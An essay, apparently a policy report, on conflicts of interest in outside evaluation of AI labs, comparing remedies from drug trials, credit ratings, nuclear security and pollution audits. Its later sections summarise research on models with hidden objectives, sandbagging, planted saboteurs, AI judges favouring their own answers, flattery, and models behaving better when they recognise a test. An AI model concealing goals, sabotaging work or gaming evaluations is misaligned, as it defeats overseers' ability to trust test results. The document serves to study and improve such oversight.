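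Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Working inside an AI company reduces this danger because evaluators can use the company's computers and leave confidential material in its offices.

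A cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor would reduce the risk further. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who could move there directly. But tight restrictions make it harder to recruit evaluators in a field with few qualified people.

The effect of a ban on simultaneous work depends on whether it applies to individuals or to organisations. METR could probably manage if a person embedded at Anthropic had to stay away from OpenAI. If the ban covered METR as a whole, it could no longer compare companies as it did when it put the same questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its industry-wide risk report. It would also depend more on its one remaining host, so it would have more to lose by annoying that company.

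The trade-secret argument is hardest to judge when the same fact matters for both competition and safety. For example, a rival would benefit from knowing how much AI speeds up a company's research, and an evaluator needs to know this to judge whether the company has crossed a capability threshold. One person told Reuters that this overlap can lead to disputes and redactions. The company usually wins such disputes if its contract lets it redact anything non-public.

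### Friends in the industry and continued access

METR acknowledges, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers cover family and housemates but not friends.

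A stricter rule could exclude many of the people able to do the work, since AI safety is a small field in which researchers often know one another. Social ties don't always make people lenient, and METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't support its own conclusion. But friendships may make an evaluator more willing to accept a colleague's explanation, and six people working in Anthropic's offices will probably make more friends there. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff of the evaluation organisation who work outside the company periodically review the findings. They also suggest rotating evaluators, although this would lose some knowledge of the company's systems.

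METR itself provides the best evidence of how dependence affects a report. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims. The report doesn't identify those calls, so readers can't tell how much they mattered. METR's motive was partly public-spirited, because it hoped other companies would agree to investigations too, but a good motive can still make a report gentler.

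A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

Gyges is right that Anthropic can end METR's access, but doing so would now be awkward because Anthropic has publicly announced the arrangement and journalists would ask why METR had left. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a gradual reduction in access. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of METR's main technical contact may have made some employees more cautious.

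### Testing by rival labs and governments

A competing lab has the skill and computing power to test a model, and it doesn't depend on the developer for money. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results that August. Each could use tests that the other had not designed its models to pass.

A rival lab has a different conflict of interest, since it gains if its competitor looks unsafe. Two labs that test each other may exaggerate faults, or go easy on each other because each can retaliate. If both publish their methods, other researchers can check for exaggeration by repeating the tests, at least on public models. But a lab is very unlikely to let a competitor's staff watch it train its next model, so this kind of testing can't replace embedded evaluators.

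Government institutes don't sell competing models or need a lab's fees, and they can work with secret information about weapons that a company's staff may not be allowed to see. But in the US and Britain they have mostly had to ask for access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI systems for the US government, works through voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

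Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details of the administration's voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Organisations on the left and right asked for it to be published. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If the government keeps its standards secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company passed a demanding test or an easy one.

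### What the laws require

US states have begun to regulate outside evaluation, but their laws leave much of the choice to the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main laws.

Illinois SB 315, adopted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The developer must "retain a third party", so it finds and hires its own auditor, as a company hires a credit rating agency. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the duty to publish a safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework might pass. Developers can also release several models between audits. Anthropic released four new versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026.

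California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply to a state agency for official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. This should make it harder for a company to present an unqualified or closely connected firm as independent. But SB 813 doesn't require any developer to be evaluated. A company that expects a bad result can decline an evaluation, and one that wants a certificate may still be able to choose the most lenient designated evaluator. Under a companion law, AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state by 2029.

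Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce would have to verify every six months that a large developer was reducing catastrophic risks. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator could still look for a lenient one among those that are competent.

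The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders test their models, which is a broader duty than an audit of paperwork. Charnock and colleagues want to go further by having embedded evaluators take serious concerns to the company's board, and to the government if the board fails to act.

A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 lets the state select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. The state decides what is safe enough, and the evaluators test whether systems meet that standard. But the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI often have no agreed standard that a system could fail.

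### Separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues ask how evaluators could be financially independent of the companies they assess without burdening taxpayers. They treat this as a problem of collecting money in a fund, selecting qualified evaluators and paying them from it. The idea resembles Gujarat's central pool and the board that the US Senate proposed in 2010 for assigning credit rating agencies.

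Who selects the evaluator matters as much as who pays. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from a lab, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The report would then cost the evaluator $3 million of next year's expected income. Paying the same fee through a common fund wouldn't change this if the lab could still pick another evaluator. If an outside body assigned evaluators at random, and the lab had no influence over that body, the lab could no longer punish the evaluator for a critical report by replacing it.

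The fund would also need a rule for how much each company pays. If companies paid only for the tests they received, they would have a reason to argue for fewer. A fixed charge based on a company's size or its use of computing power would avoid this, and the fund could spend more on whichever company seemed to pose the greatest risk.

Random assignment is harder for embedded evaluators than it was for pollution auditors in Gujarat, which had plenty of audit firms. Few organisations can assess the internal systems of a leading AI lab. Embedded evaluators also need time to learn those systems, so assignments would probably have to last two or three years rather than a few months.

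Labs would object to admitting people they had not chosen. International nuclear inspections offer a possible compromise. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends, partly so that the state can protect industrial secrets, but the agency still runs the inspection. Similarly, an AI lab could be allowed to reject a named person with a close tie to a competitor, but the fund would choose the replacement.

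## What the cases share, where they differ, and what each remedy would do in a lab

An AI company that wants to borrow a remedy has to ask how closely its position resembles that of a drug maker, a bond issuer or a nuclear plant.

| Case | Who chose the tester | Who paid | Where influence entered, or could have | Remedy tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | Anthropic | Anthropic | Scrutiny of unwelcome results; interpretation | Outside review | METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low |
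| OpenAI's launches | OpenAI | OpenAI | Decision to stop testing; interpretation | Internal channels for concerns | Two employees reached top executives but did not get the monitoring they wanted |
| Forensic experts in an experiment | Researchers, at random | One side, as the experts believed | Interpretation | More structured scoring | Smaller gaps between the sides |
| Drug trials | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Choice of test; what is reported | Blinding, pre-registration, a regulator that can refuse | The sponsor's advantage survived blinding but was about zero in the few pre-registered trials |
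| Credit ratings | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Interpretation; what is reported | Separating analysts from sales staff; legal settlements | No sign of less bias after the settlements in the one kind of loan studied |
| Card terminals | Usually the maker | Usually the maker | Unknown, because the reports stayed secret | Laboratory evaluation | Both models passed, and researchers then defeated both |
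| Mock attacks on nuclear plants | The industry's lobby group | The industry | Choice of test; effort | Government inspectors on site | Inspectors refused to clear a plant that attackers had entered |
| Boeing's certification staff | Boeing | Boeing | Interpretation; what is reported | Separate reporting line; FAA approval of members | Fewer openings for retaliation, but a new allegation of pressure |
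| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The factory, then chance | The factory, then a central pool | Effort; what is reported | Random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks together | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
| Company audits in China | The company | The company | Scrutiny of errors | Rotation of partners | More corrections just before and after a handover |

In every case except the forensic experiment, the organisation under test or its industry originally chose and paid the tester. That is partly because researchers study conflicts of interest where they are obvious, so the table is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating how common distorted results are. The clearest improvements came in Gujarat and in drug approval, where someone without a stake took over a decision or could check the evidence directly. Boeing's new reporting line and the rating agencies'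 settlements left the old decision-makers in place and achieved less. But pollution is easier to measure than the soundness of a rating or an aircraft design, so part of the difference may be that researchers could detect improvements in pollution more easily.

### How far the comparisons carry over

Engineers in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's reading within weeks, and investors eventually learn which bonds default, but nobody may ever learn how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. Suppose evaluators think each release carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe when the true figure is 1%. Twenty releases would pass without a catastrophe 98% of the time if the evaluators were right and 82% if they were wrong, so they could learn very little from a clean record. Paying evaluators for accuracy won't work for such risks, because there is nothing to measure their accuracy against. The warning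 about bias applies more strongly, since later events are less likely to expose a mistake. Smaller faults do come to light quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

Engineers can also list in advance most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this isn't true of general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A safety inspector at Boeing can largely work from known requirements, but an evaluator at a lab must also judge whether the list of dangers is complete. Choosing what to test therefore leaves more room for bias in a lab than in a factory.

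Few people are qualified to examine a leading lab's systems, so rotation and random assignment are harder to copy there. In this respect, the mock attacks on nuclear plants are a closer comparison than Gujarat's audits, because skilled attackers were scarce too.

An approved drug stays the same for decades, but a lab may replace a model within weeks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested and that evaluators should reassess each update. A single FDA-style approval would soon be out of date, so repeated audits are the better comparison. One advantage of frequent releases is that a lab can try a remedy several times a year and measure its effect.

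Unlike a pill, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The closest parallels are the guards at Y-12 who had watched simulations of the attacks, and factories that could run their filters properly on the day of an audit. Both cases support testing without warning and under realistic conditions. An honest manager could have stopped the leak at Y-12, but a model may recognise a test from its content alone, and then even an evaluator with no stake in the result would be misled. The conflict of interest still matters because an evaluator who wants the model released has less reason to question good behaviour.

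### Blinding the graders

People can't read thousands of transcripts before each release, so labs have AI models grade many of them. The grader may come from the same company as the model under test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how much models favour their own answers. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. When the researchers revealed the models' names, the gap shrank by only about 0.09 places.

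Hiding the name didn't make these graders impartial. A model probably writes the kind of answer it rates highly, so it can favour its own work without recognising it as its own. But the graders' rankings were compared with those of other models, not doctors, so the comparison doesn't show whose ranking was right.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the task by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored all the sets from 1 to 7. With no labels, their preference for their own sets disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences in quality and strictness and left out two models that gave almost everything similar scores. When the sets were labelled, models gave an average of about 4.9 to those labelled as their own and about 4.5 to those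 labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

Ansari and colleagues found the opposite, with slightly less self-preference when they revealed the names. Their labels were product names, whereas Chae and colleagues said only whether a set was the judge's own or another model's. Product names also carry reputations. In one comparison in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the score for Claude's texts fell from 60% to about 18% when the judges saw them labelled as Gemini's. It is also unclear how much of the measured self-preference is real, since Chae and colleagues cite research that attributes almost 90% of it to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

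None of these experiments asked models to judge whether behaviour was dangerous, so the size of the bias in safety tests is unknown. Removing labels is easy enough to be worth doing anyway. Ansari and colleagues also recommend panels of graders from different model families, though a lab would then have to show confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. A lab can blind human graders by mixing the new model's transcripts with an older model's. As in drug trials, blinding protects only the measurement, because the people who choose the tests and try to draw out a model's abilities usually have to know which model they are working on.

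### Planted flaws

A lab can plant flaws in its models to measure how well its staff search for unknown dangers, which lets it reward them for searching well. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, another team looks for it, and the lab counts how often the searchers miss it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden aim, and three found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

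*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it had learned not to admit, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned it from examples.

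Such figures make it easier to interpret a search that finds nothing. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault and the search catches 58% of faults without false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. With a catch rate of 35.5%, it lowers the chance only to about 6.7%. Assuming no false alarms is generous, since every model in the set had a planted behaviour and the investigator had no chance to flag a fault-free one.

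Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and gave them to an auditor along with two benign models. Working with an automated agent, the auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the others was lost among some 2,100 transcripts. Coin tosses would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so the auditor's success was probably not luck. But the saboteurs made no effort to hide, and an auditor who misses more than half of saboteurs in the long run could still catch three out of three.

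Testers did much worse when a red team tried to fool them. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers had to decide which of five models were concealing their abilities. After 160 combined hours, they had classified one model correctly and had wrongly labelled all three harmless models as concealing abilities. With more access and another 80 hours, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate a general miss rate because the study had only one team of testers and few models.

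A company could make its audits look good by planting flaws that are easy to find, so outsiders should choose some of the flaws. The people searching for them should also not know when they are being tested, since they may try harder if they do. Both measures cost money, because each flaw requires training another model and keeping it away from real work.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A capability threshold in a safety policy is a partial form of pre-registration, because the company publishes it before testing the model. But it doesn't specify which tests count or what score would decide whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic did set cutoff scores for some of its automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6, though not for the staff survey. When one score came out slightly too high to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic relied on other evidence. The cutoff didn't determine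 the outcome, but it made the switch visible.

Companies also change test conditions from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and Claude 4 on all 500 with fewer tools. It averaged Opus 4.5's results over 5 attempts and Opus 4.6's over 25, then went back to 5. OpenAI has used 477 tasks. These changes can have innocent causes, such as technical failures that spoil some attempts in the week before a launch. But someone who sees only the final score can't tell whether the company chose the conditions before or after it saw the results.

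A company may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, and a small change to the test can bring the score below a required threshold. Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 dangerous tasks and the company needs a score below 60%. If the team drops 11 of the solved tasks as faulty, the score becomes 289 out of 489, or 59.1%. The model now passes, though each exclusion may have been reasonable.

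A strict plan would do harm if it stopped red teams from following hunches. A working jailbreak proves that a safeguard failed, so a lab should accept it as evidence whether or not it was in the plan. The strength of a claim that testers found nothing depends on how hard they looked, so the lab can register the hours, staff, access and stopping date for exploratory work and leave the methods open. If a tester finds something ambiguous, the team can write a fixed test for it and run it on fresh examples, rather than treat one strange transcript as proof of danger.

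Publishing a detailed plan early could let test questions leak into a model's training data. The lab could instead give a sealed copy to an outsider and publish the plan with the results. As in medicine, someone also has to compare the plan with the results.

A register would show outsiders which tests never led to a publication. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former lab employees, who disagree about how freely they can publish. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler met resistance at OpenAI to research that drew attention to extreme risks, while Leo Gao, another researcher there, said the company published most such work. The author thinks lack of time and minor results probably explain most unpublished research, but says the evidence is limited.

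### Rotation and separate roles

Reviewers are the easiest people in a lab to rotate because they need to understand an evaluation but don't have to build it. Each could review two or three releases and then hand over to a colleague on a fixed date. Specialists are harder to move, because an expert on biological weapons can't take over the tests of computer security. A lab that rotated them would also lose their knowledge of its test software and of how earlier models had misled them. The evidence from auditing is mixed, so a lab could reasonably try rotating reviewers, but rotating everyone would be risky.

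Separating roles keeps that knowledge in the company. When Bowman and colleagues wrote Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, two other employees reviewed it. METR received an unredacted draft of their review and interviewed key employees, so managers would have found it hard to soften the internal criticism without METR noticing.

Some people still held more than one role. Samuel Bowman, the report's lead author, is also the human auditor in Anthropic's pre-release audits, which the report cited as evidence that the risk was low. He was also the auditor in the later exercise with planted saboteurs, where his success supported the method. Evan Hubinger, who had reviewed the report, was another author of that exercise. These overlaps aren't evidence of bias, and their account openly describes the automated auditor's failures. But even a large lab may have too few suitable people to keep every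 role separate.

### Failures that only outsiders catch

Insiders can follow every other remedy and still overlook the same problem. Blinded graders may accurately score the wrong test, and a registered plan may leave out the most serious danger. A new reviewer still works for the same executives and may also own shares in the company. An outsider with enough access can notice the missing danger, compare the published report with internal records, and challenge the company's reading of its own policy before a release. The outsider can also reveal that executives overruled their evaluators, if the contract allows it.

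### When labs gain from sounding the alarm

Critics also accuse labs of exaggerating danger. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that by June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in rules that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, said the labs' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing".

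The charge returned in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". President Donald Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (Basu, *"I am the Hoax Buster": Trump's war on AI doomers gets personal*, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites experts and former government evaluators who thought Anthropic and OpenAI wanted public favour and a say in their own safety rules shortly before they sold shares to the public.

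Anthropic replied it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, rather than "all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

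*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defends the labs against these theories. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere evaluator can still be biased. Someone who joined a lab because they feared AI may be quick to see a threat in an ambiguous transcript.

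Some researchers think this already happens. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, a model's covert pursuit of harmful goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They say the ape researchers read human traits into the animals and relied too much on anecdotes, and they urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

A lab can be biased toward both exaggeration and reassurance because the two biases affect different claims. It may gain if people believe that future AI will be enormously powerful, and also if they believe that its current model is safe. The incentive to exaggerate is likely to affect forecasts and speeches most, and the incentive to reassure is likely to affect the tests that decide a release. The division isn't strict, as OpenAI's warning about Astra showed. Outsiders can't easily check either kind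 of claim about unreleased models, which the labs see weeks before the public does, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Including harmless models in planted-flaw exercises helps counter exaggeration by exposing testers who raise too many alarms.

### One test from plan to report

Suppose a lab wants to release a coding model in six weeks. Its policy requires extra monitoring if the model deliberately damages users' work in at least one task in 1,000. All the details and figures below are invented.

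1. Plan. Evaluators who don't report to the launch manager write down the tasks, tools, grading rules and pass mark, which is no confirmed sabotage in 3,000 tasks. A model that sabotages one task in 1,000 would pass about 5% of the time. The evaluators leave a sealed copy of the plan with an outside reviewer, which prevents anyone from quietly dropping tasks or moving the mark. The strict mark has a cost, because a model that sabotages only one task in 10,000 would still fail about 26% of the time.

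2. Choice of tasks. The outside reviewer replaces 500 of the tasks with new ones. This makes it harder for the lab to test only situations that it knows the model handles well. In return, the lab has to give the reviewer access to confidential systems.

3. Open search. A red team gets 200 hours to look for sabotage by any method and logs everything it tries. The search may catch a fault that the fixed tasks miss, and the guaranteed hours stop the launch manager from ending it early. They also mean that the lab can't bring the launch forward.

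4. Planted sabotage. Another team trains a flawed model and mixes 100 transcripts of its sabotage with the real ones. The graders catch 80. The plan says to divide 3,000 by the catch rate, so the lab now has to run 3,750 tasks. This prevents a careless search from passing as a clean result, at the cost of 750 extra tasks and a dangerous model to keep secure.

5. Blind grading. AI graders from two developers score the transcripts without seeing which model produced them. People then read every flagged transcript and a random 200 of the others. This reduces favouritism and selective follow-up. At 15 minutes each, the random sample takes 50 hours, and a competitor's model processes some of the lab's confidential work.

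6. Decision. The graders find one apparent case of sabotage by the new model. The launch manager blames a corrupted file. Two reviewers who have never worked on this family of models check the file without knowing which model used it, find it intact and confirm the sabotage. Their check prevents the lab from explaining away an unwelcome result. The lab has to add monitoring and launches a week late.

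7. Report. The lab publishes the plan, any departures from it, the confirmed case, the red team's findings and the graders' 80% catch rate. The outside reviewer states whether any redactions affect the conclusion. This makes it hard to leave out bad results, but it brings unwelcome publicity and may give attackers some useful information.

Even after doing all this, the lab could still be wrong if the model recognised the tasks as tests and sabotaged only real work. Treutlein and colleagues left for future research the case of models that notice they are being evaluated. The lab can make the tasks as much like real work as possible, but it would also have to keep checking samples of what the model does after release.
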